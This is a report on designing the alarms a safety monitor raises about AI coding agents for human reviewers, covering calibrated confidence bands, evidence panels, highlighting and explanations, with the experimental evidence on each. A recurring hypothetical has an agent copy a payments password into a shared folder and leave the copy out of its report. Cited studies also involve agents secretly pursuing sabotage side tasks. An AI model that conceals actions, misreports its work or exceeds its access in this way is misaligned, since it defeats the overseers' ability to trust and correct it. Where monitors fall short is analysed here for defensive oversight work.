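| Low | 68 | 2 | 3% | 6.8 hours | Probably acceptable, but 300 times likelier to be bad than the average session |
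| Medium | 33 | 5 | 15% | 1.3 hours | Still probably acceptable, but worth a proper look |
| High | 15 | 9 | 60% | 20 minutes | More likely real than not, though two in five are false |

Each label needs a figure beside it showing how often alarms with that label are true, because the labels alone would mislead people. "Medium" suggests an even chance, but 28 of the 33 medium alarms are false. A reviewer who suspended the agent on every "high" alarm without looking further would be wrong six times a day.

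Whether a 3% alarm deserves any time depends on what the mistakes cost. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, closing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Investigating is cheaper when

p ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%, and the company should investigate the medium and high bands. If a miss is fifty times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 2%, and the company should investigate the low band too. The reviewer therefore needs to know the severity as well as the confidence.

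Bands also suit the small amount of data a company is likely to have. If 3 of 100 past alarms in a group were real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Counts this small are too imprecise to justify showing an 11% alarm differently from a 14% one.

### Alarms that state their likelihood

Researchers who study control rooms have tested graded alarms for decades. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* reports a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk in which 44 students monitored a simulated chemical plant while also doing arithmetic. The system raised an alarm on 68 of every 100 containers, and about 29 of the 68 were faulty. One group saw a single kind of alarm. Two other groups saw the same 68 alarms divided into grades. The researchers told everyone how often each kind of alarm was right.

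| Display | Share of alarms right | Alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions, and those with three grades made the fewest. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not change significantly.

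The students with three grades ignored nearly all of the 18% alarms, although about six of the 34 were real. Ignoring them was sensible in the experiment, where a miss and a needless repair each lost two points, but it would be a mistake at a company where a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless repair. Reviewers may treat the lowest band as no alarm at all unless the company tells them what to do with it.

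A company could get some of the same benefit by raising the alarm threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared a four-stage system (an all-clear and three grades of alarm) with a two-stage system that had a stricter threshold. With either one, people told real faults from false alarms better than with a lenient two-stage system. Only the stricter threshold also reduced the number of faults that the person and system together missed, even though the system alone missed more. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, found that 48 participants made more correct decisions with four stages than with three, but five stages brought no further improvement.

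Graded alarms seem to help most when people are busy and can't check them. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people using graded alarms responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the true ones, particularly under a high workload. The students in the chemical plant had five seconds to decide and no other information. A reviewer of AI agents can open the session record, so the case for graded alarms is weaker. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015), people could check alarms against further information, and graded alarms had no advantage over plain ones, even when checking became more burdensome.

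Graded messages may even make reviewers less accurate. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested students who looked for weapons in baggage images with the help of a detector. When the detector was 90% reliable, students who saw graded messages such as "Warning" and "Possible safe" had an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, below the detector's own 2.56. With plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages, students did slightly better than the detector. This is weak evidence because only six people worked at each level of reliability, but vague messages could plausibly lead people to doubt a system that is usually right.

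Which figure the display shows also matters. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions can still be wrong in most of its alarms, and people find it hard to work out one figure from the other. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 people steer simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats in the drones' photographs. Some people learned how often the detector's alarms and all-clears were right. Others learned only what share of threats it caught and what share of harmless scenes it cleared. The choice of figure didn't change their trust in the detector or their accuracy at finding threats, but it changed how they spent their time. With the less reliable detector, 92% of all-clears were correct. People who knew this accepted 84% of them without checking, while those who had the catch and clearance rates accepted only 38%, and the extra checking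 hurt their steering.

### Effects on trust and effects on accuracy

In experiments with AI models, too, a confidence score changes people's behaviour more readily than it improves their answers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of them also saw a message saying that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. Those who saw the message switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't switched at about the same rate whether the model was confident or not.

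The score led people to trust the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so when a low score led people to rely on their own guesses, those guesses were poor too. If that is right, a confidence score will improve a reviewer's accuracy only when the reviewer has or can find information the monitor lacks, such as whether the developer asked for the password copy in a separate chat.

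A score might also anchor reviewers, pulling their own estimates towards it. Half of Zhang's participants never saw the model's prediction, but those in this half who saw its confidence still handed more decisions over to the model when its confidence was high. However, the model was well calibrated, so it was reasonable to follow the number. A proper test of anchoring would give different reviewers different scores for the same alarm.

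Anchoring does the most harm when the score is wrong, and people may not notice that it is. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had help judging an AI's scores recognised that it was underconfident, significantly more than among those without help. The same kind of help also lowered people's trust in an overconfident AI.

Calibrating a score may not change how people use it. Nizri and colleagues had 150 people decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 decide whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model changed neither their trust in it nor how closely their decisions followed its predictions. Their decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers using prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities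 and underweight large ones. The adjustment compensates by lowering small probabilities and raising large ones. With the formula and setting that Nizri's team used, an unadjusted 3% alarm would feel like about 8%, and an unadjusted 60% alarm like about 53%.

A safety monitor should probably not adjust its confidence figures in this way. The displayed figures would no longer match the count of past alarms, and the experiment measured how closely people followed the model, not whether they decided better. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and others in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy. Exaggeration can help when the model is usually right and people are too reluctant to follow it. In a queue where 86% of alarms are false, it would mostly persuade reviewers to confirm false alarms.

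More detailed scores have their own problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on eight difficult medical questions, showing them AI answers that were wrong half the time. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more. When people saw a score for each step of the reasoning, they did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. No format reliably improved accuracy. A monitor that attached a score to every claim in its explanation might similarly lead reviewers to study the scores instead of the session record.

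### Words such as "likely"

Describing confidence in words avoids false precision, but people interpret the words inconsistently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% relied on one that began "I'm quite sure it's". Nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", although a speaker who is 90% sure could honestly use it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied most on strongly worded answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

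People also take the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). A reviewer might therefore read "likely" as more certain on an alarm about a payments password than on one about a misnamed file, even if the monitor was equally confident in both.

Softer wording may not make people more careful. In *The message matters*, people searched for cancers with the help of computer prompts. They raised about as many false alarms when the prompt described a cancer as "likely" as when it described one as "present".

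### A simulation of security triage

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that a display should combine a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on how harmful each kind of error is. They weigh the errors with the formula above, assuming that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. They report large gains on a standard network traffic dataset. The results below are for one of their two detection models.

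| Display | Rule for escalating an alert | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | Score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Raw confidence | Score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Calibrated confidence with recommendation | Probability of at least 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the analysts with fixed rules of their own choosing, so no people took part. They assumed that analysts who see raw confidence would require a score of at least 0.7, and that analysts who see the proposed display would always follow its recommendation. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.09 would reduce misses with any display. The simulation shows that the cut-off matters a great deal, but it provides no evidence about how a display affects people.

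As a safety measure, the proposed display also escalates any alert with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. This has no effect at these costs, because every such alert is already far above 0.09. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study with 40 people, 25 from a university and 15 from industry, but they left it for future work. Some of the description reads as if they had already recruited the participants.

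### How noisy a single rating is

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a second run of the monitor might have scored the credential session 0.77 instead of 0.83, too low to raise an alarm.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each rate 50 agent sessions six times, from 0 for no concern to 10 for certain harm. In half of the sessions, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful side task. No harmless session had an average rating above 2.7, but 11 of the 450 individual ratings of harmless sessions reached 5, and ten of those came from the same model. A company that relied on one rating from that model would occasionally see a harmless session rated in the middle of the scale.

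Averaging reduces this noise, but only so far. Suppose single ratings of a session vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of ρ. The average of n ratings then has a standard deviation of

σ√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, averaging six ratings reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, it falls only to 1.1, and further ratings barely help. Running one model repeatedly averages out its random variation but not the mistakes it makes every time. Different models are more likely to make different mistakes.

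Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues improved the scores further by having the three models discuss each session in a simulated chat and agree on a score. The agreed score was more accurate than the average in 19 of the 25 sabotage sessions, which only means it was more suspicious, since all of those sessions were bad. The agreed scores on harmless sessions stayed low, but 25 harmless sessions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 11%, which would mean more than 20,000 false alarms a day at the invented company. Discussion was no better than averaging when the researchers tested groups of copies of one model on counting disks in a jar and judging research papers.

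An average can hide disagreement between ratings. Six ratings of 7 average 7, and so do five ratings of 8 and one of 2. The 2 might be a fluke, or that run might have picked up the developer's request for the copy. Showing "six ratings, from 2 to 8" would give the reviewer a reason to look for what the others missed. The company would need to save the ratings before any discussion, because the models almost always adopted the agreed score afterwards, with 417 of 447 new ratings matching it exactly. The study did not involve human reviewers, so we don't know whether seeing the spread would improve their decisions.

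### Whether to hide the score

There is a reasonable case for hiding the score. Showing it did not make people more accurate in Zhang's experiment, and it may anchor them. A reviewer who opens an alarm marked "3%" expects to find nothing and may stop looking too soon, as people do when they search for rare targets.

The main objection is that reviewers need the score to allocate their time. Suppose the company has only 9.6 hours for reviewing, enough for 48 alarms. Reviewers who start with the high band and then take the medium band will see 14 of the day's 16 real cases, compared with about seven if they take alarms in random order. This agrees with the drone experiment, where better figures improved people's use of time but not their accuracy at finding threats.

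Software can sort the queue by score without showing reviewers the score, but reviewers who know how it is sorted will guess that the early alarms are the serious ones. Mixing the score bands within each batch would make guessing harder. The display could reveal an alarm's band after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

The reviewer does need the band at that point to decide whether to keep looking. Suppose a 12-minute search finds proof in 80% of real cases and never in false ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a low-band alarm is real falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the reviewer can reasonably close it. The chance that a high-band alarm is real falls from 60% to 23%, which is still higher than the chance for a medium-band alarm that nobody has opened.

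## Showing the evidence behind the alarm

In most real cases, a reviewer will find the proof in a 12-minute search only if the display helps. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 2,900 words in that time. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested monitors on real coding sessions that averaged about 54,000 tokens, or very roughly 40,000 words. Reading one in full would take nearly three hours, and reading the sessions behind all 116 of the company's daily alarms would take more than 300 hours.

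### What each format lets a reviewer check

The company could show the full transcript, a summary, quotations linked to their place in the record, a transcript with suspicious steps highlighted, or a timeline of the agent's actions alongside its task instructions and permissions. The times below are rough estimates for a session of average length.

| Format | What the reviewer can check | Time needed |
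|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything on record, including what the monitor overlooked | Nearly 3 hours |
| Summary | Whether the account is plausible, but not whether it is true | Under a minute |
| Linked quotations | Whether each quoted action happened, and what came just before and after it | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Highlighted steps | The marked actions in context, and anything else the reviewer chooses to read | About 5 minutes for the marks, up to 3 hours for the rest |
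| Timeline with instructions and permissions | What happened in what order, who asked for it, and what the agent was allowed to do | 5 to 10 minutes |

The full transcript is the most complete format, but few reviewers would read all of it carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their AI assistant's output.

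A summary is shorter than the full record, but the reviewer has to trust whoever wrote it. In the credential session, the agent's closing message leaves out the password copy. A summary by the monitor would probably include the copy, but it might contain mistakes. Links to the record make those mistakes easier to catch. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links between phrases in an AI-written summary and the matching passages in its source. With the links, readers answered questions faster and more accurately, and accuracy improved most when the summary contained made-up claims. The experiment used only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question.

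A quotation also needs enough surrounding text to make sense. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. One quotation named an officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used any force. Long quotations were also hard to interpret, and when a quotation wasn't enough to check an answer, people often went back to searching by keyword. For an agent's action, a sensible default is to quote the command and its result, with a link to the steps before and after.

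Timelines help people find their way around a session. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of a coding agent's steps with the agent's ordinary text log. People answered one question about each of 10 real sessions, on what the agent had done, where an error occurred or what caused it. They were faster and more accurate with the visual display. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people on similar questions about an agent's activity and output. A reviewer can answer all of these questions from the record of what happened. To judge whether the agent should have done it, the reviewer also needs the agent's instructions and permissions. The timeline should show these separately, because an agent may have permission to write to a shared folder even though nobody asked it to put a password there.

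### Faster checking without better judgement

A display can make checking easier without making people better at it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code.

In the first study, each participant had the agent do three jobs at once: order a pizza, collect tuna recipes, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The display listed the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants could step in at any time, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth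 ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

One participant's order was for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, though the browser showed only two. The monitor should therefore show the reviewer the actual result of an action as well as the agent's description of it.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

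| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification display did best but took longest to use, and participants using it went back to the full record more often. The comparison is only suggestive, because each display came with different questions, some of which may have been easier.

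When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but left out the details that contained the errors. Some participants were reassured just by having evidence to look at. One accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

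The third study compared an improved display with the ordinary one. The new display combined requirements and assumptions with highlights in the full record, and clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. When they caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers out of 48.

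The gain of two answers arose because participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the time saving is uncertain too. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

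One likely and easily avoided cause of the extra confidence is that the new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record said the agent had met it, even if that was false. A monitor's display should use a tick only when software has checked the result independently. It should also distinguish "contradicted" from "not found", as the researchers' final display did. One participant in the second study preferred the specification display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested unjustified confidence in the result.

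### Checks that could not have revealed the fault

People can also become overconfident through their own checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Several recalled accepting plausible work without checking it properly and realising this only later. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

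The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could inspect the code, run it or question the agent.

They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Very few had simply skipped the checking:

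- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the supplied tests.
- In 40, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could expose the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what that evidence meant.

They went on to fix the defect in 26 of those 30 cases, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

One task involved adding up a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

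Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, though part of the difference is probably the time it took to repair the code. Extra checks alone were not enough, since participants did them in about 92% of cases in both halves of the experiment but fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In the second half, they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Skill also seems to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

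Probability theory explains why some checks are useless. For any finding,

odds of misbehaviour after = odds before × [chance of the finding if the agent misbehaved / chance of the finding if it did not]

In the credential session, a reviewer can click on the copy command and confirm that it ran. But the command would be there whether the agent was hiding a way back in or following the developer's instructions, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of rerunning the developer's test. These checks may make the reviewer more confident, but a finding can help the reviewer decide between the two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other.

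Experienced developers often rely on checks of this weak kind. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. When they reviewed finished work, they used four shortcuts:

- assuming that the agent had followed its plan
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
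- glancing over summaries and other output for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer who reviewed the plan and the result said, "I don't care what it does in between."

Any of these shortcuts could lead a reviewer to close the credential alarm. The agent planned to fix the test, the test now passes, and the closing summary contains nothing alarming. A reviewer who doesn't know the payment software may also assume that the password had to go in the shared folder. The misbehaviour, if there was any, happened "in between". Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, and most of them gave agents small tasks, where shortcuts are less risky. Some were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line. A reviewer responding to an alarm also has more reason to be suspicious than a developer checking routine work, but may still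 use the same shortcuts when the queue is long.

### What highlighting hides

Highlighting the password copy saves the reviewer from searching 40,000 words for it, but also makes the reviewer less likely to notice anything else. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in radiology, where software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and in simplified search tasks that imitate reading scans.

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a T among rotated Ls on a cloudy background. A third of the displays contained a T. One group had no help. For the other two, a red circle often marked one of the letters. When there was a T, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

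| Group | T found when circled | T found when another letter was circled | T found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Usually accurate circles | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Usually inaccurate circles | 84% | 62% | 67% |

Accurate circles helped overall, but when they marked the wrong letter, people did much worse than people with no help. They also gave up sooner. When there was no T but a circle marked another letter, people with accurate circles searched for 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for people without circles.

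Stopping sooner was partly sensible. The experiment's design implies that when the accurate circles marked the wrong letter, a T was present elsewhere only 20% of the time, compared with 43% for the inaccurate circles. A reviewer who learns that the monitor usually highlights the right step has the same reason to stop early. A better monitor could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its remaining errors.

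The effect also appears among specialists. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when AI software failed to mark the cancer. Eye-tracking showed they looked at those scans less closely. An abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, apparently describes the same research. It reports on 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. Readers also took longer when the software made many marks, spending 34 seconds on scans with four or more and 25 seconds on scans with none.

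Marks can widen people's search as well as narrow it. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that when a box correctly marked a suspicious area on a chest X-ray, three radiologists looked at more of the lungs and took about five seconds longer than they did without the box. Another 12 X-rays had a growth but showed no box, even in the session with boxes. On these, one radiologist detected two growths in that session and eight in the session without boxes, while the other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. In breast screening, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that AI support led radiologists to look at less of the breast, although their accuracy improved.

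Warning people that a computer's marks may be wrong helps only somewhat. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested people without medical training on breast scans with added tumours. A mild warning that the marks could mislead made no difference. A strong warning, with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. But when only 10% of scans contained a tumour, the strong warning reduced false alarms and not misses. Another option is to hide the marks until after a first search, which reduced misses overall in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

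The size of the effect may differ for agent monitoring, because reading a session takes minutes rather than the seconds needed to search a picture. But highlighting only the password copy would make it even easier to miss a security check that the agent disabled later. The display could reduce this risk by listing every action that changed a permission, a security setting or a file outside the project, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Simple fixed rules could produce this list without relying on the monitor.

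### Finding the evidence and understanding it

Quotations and highlights are only useful if the monitor picks the right steps. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models on this, using three sets of 100 examples. In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the model had to identify what the code did that the documentation no longer specified. In another, they changed the code's behaviour in ways that broke the documented requirements but passed the existing tests. The third set contained real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model saw each session only up to the objection and had to identify that decision.

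Each model worked once from the original material and once with an "evidence-grounded behaviour graph". For a coding session, this graph groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and links every item to its source. Fixed rules build the graph, without a language model.

Models working from the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the real sessions. With the graph, all eight models improved, to between 37% and 61%. Even with the graph, the best models cited none of the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten. Without the graph, the average rate across three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

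Better retrieval did not always improve understanding. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for changed code, the graph raised its score for locating the changes from 0.46 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for explaining what they did stayed at 0.60. Sun and colleagues conclude that retrieving evidence and understanding a decision are distinct.

Their analysis of three models' failures supports this. In 69% to 81% of failures on the two code-based sets, the model had the necessary evidence but misjudged the decision or failed to describe it fully. The same was true of every failure on the real sessions, but there the evidence was unlikely to be missing, because the graph for a session keeps the whole sequence of actions.

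Sun and colleagues also tested whether the same three models could tell sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing from sessions that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision but also 84% of those without one, a d′ of about 0.6. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, so it detected fewer of these decisions but separated the two kinds of session better, with a d′ of about 1.1. Without the graph, d′ was about 0.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.3 for GLM-5.3. These results come from only 50 sessions of each kind, and newer models may do better.

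Correct evidence can support a wrong conclusion. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a coding agent ran four checks on a connection to an outside service, and all four passed. The agent reported that the connection worked, but the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A monitor could accurately quote "4 of 4 passed", but the reviewer would also need to see that the software had made no live requests.

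The study measured models, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers would decide better with the graph. It does suggest that a company should evaluate a monitor's choice of evidence separately from its interpretation, since an explanation can cite real evidence and still mislead. It also suggests that linked quotations are useful even when the monitor's interpretation is poor, because the reviewer can read the same steps and reach a different conclusion.

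### An evidence panel for the credential session

For the credential session, the company could combine linked quotations with a short timeline. Each step number would link to the full record. The step numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the panel | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Developer's instruction | Step 1: "Fix the failing payments test." The message does not mention copying the password. |
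| Permissions | The agent may read the settings file and write to the shared folder. |
| Before | Step 38: the test fails because it cannot reach the database. Step 40: the agent opens the settings file that contains the password. |
| Flagged action | Step 41: the agent copies the password into a new file in the shared folder. The command succeeds. |
| After | Step 42: the test passes. Step 43: the agent reports the pass and does not mention the copy. No recorded step deletes the new file. |
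| Other sensitive actions | None found by the fixed rules. |
| What would make this innocent | The developer asked for the copy. Status: no request found in this session; other chats not searched. |

The panel should quote the copy command but mask the password, or the alarm will expose it to more people. It should leave out interpretations such as "concealed" and "unauthorised". Earlier related alarms can go elsewhere in the display.

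The last row lists a check that could change the reviewer's decision. The alarm is in the medium band, so it starts with a 15% chance of being real. Suppose a thorough search would find a request for the copy in 60% of innocent cases and 3% of bad ones, perhaps because the developer had asked for something similar in those bad cases. If the reviewer finds a request, the chance of misbehaviour falls to about 1%. If a thorough search finds none, it rises to about 30%. The action is still more likely to be innocent than not, so the reviewer should ask the developer before treating it as misbehaviour.

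The status matters because an incomplete search is weaker evidence. If the developer usually makes such requests in a separate chat, finding none in this session barely changes the probability that one was made. If the display showed only "no request found", the reviewer might take it as proof that nobody had asked.

A monitor might also suggest the wrong innocent explanation. If the password is a dummy that opens only a test database, it hardly matters whether the developer asked for the copy. The company could keep a short list of innocent explanations for each category of alarm, drawn from past false alarms, and have the monitor pick the one that best fits the session. The reviewer should be able to open the rest of the list, because someone who rules out the only explanation shown may conclude too quickly that the agent misbehaved.

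The panel takes about a minute to read, and opening its links might take another three. That leaves roughly eight of the 12 minutes to search the other chats or message the developer.

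## Adding a written explanation

The evidence panel for the credential session leaves out the monitor's assessment. The company could add it as a paragraph arguing that the agent had no need to copy the password and should have reported doing so. This might help reviewers tell true alarms from false ones, or it might only make them more likely to agree with the monitor.

### Confirming more alarms without judging them better

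Suppose the company tests the panel with and without an explanation, using alarms it already knows to be true or false. Without the explanation, reviewers confirm 70% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. With it, they confirm 85% and 20%. The last row of the table is the bell-curve model's prediction of what would happen if reviewers had no explanation but the company told them to say "real" more readily, until they also confirmed 20% of the false alarms. The accuracy figures assume that 14% of alarms are true, as in the company's queue.

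| Display | True alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | d′ | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 87.2% |
| Explanation | 85% | 20% | 1.88 | −0.10 | 80.7% |
| No explanation, but an instruction to confirm more readily | 83% | 20% | 1.81 | −0.06 | 80.5% |

The explanation hardly changes d′. If the company tested 100 alarms of each kind, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.2, so a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The criterion, c, changes much more, so the explanation mainly makes reviewers more willing to say "real".

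Overall accuracy drops by 6.5 points because most alarms are false. In a day's queue of 116 alarms, reviewers with the explanation confirm two or three more of the 16 true alarms, but also ten more of the 100 false ones. This is worthwhile only if

0.14 × 0.15 × C(miss) > 0.86 × 0.10 × C(false confirmation)

which means that a missed incident must cost more than about four false confirmations. A company that is protecting a payments database might well accept those terms. However, it could get almost the same result by changing its instructions to reviewers. Compared with that, the explanation brings in only about two more true alarms a week.

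### Effects on agreement, trust and accuracy

Several experiments have found that explaining an AI's output makes people rely on it more, even when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. People who saw only the predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions by at least as much as on accurate ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports the same result for explanations alone in a large experiment, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources.

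*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants, in fields such as medicine, finance and defence. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In these studies, complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the advice was wrong. Offering several types of explanation didn't help people recognise bad advice.

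Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, so they may have missed some experiments in which explanations worked well. They also describe the results without averaging them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that did combine results and found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

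One possible reason is that people judge whether the AI's reasons look acceptable, which is easier than judging whether its recommendation is right. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested 600 people on a task related to automated hiring. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with an AI's recommendation to help. Two AI models made the same recommendations, but one relied on words relevant to the job and the other on gendered words. Two groups each saw the words that mattered most to one of the models highlighted in the text, and a third group saw only the recommendations.

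In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. The extra overrides did not clearly improve accuracy, which averaged 59.5% without highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

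Gendered words made people more likely to override a recommendation that a woman was a teacher, whether or not she was one. As a result, the gap between how often people mistook female and male professors for teachers fell from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, but people were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Similarly, if the explanation for the credential alarm stressed the new file's odd name, a reviewer might dismiss a true alarm because the reason seemed weak.

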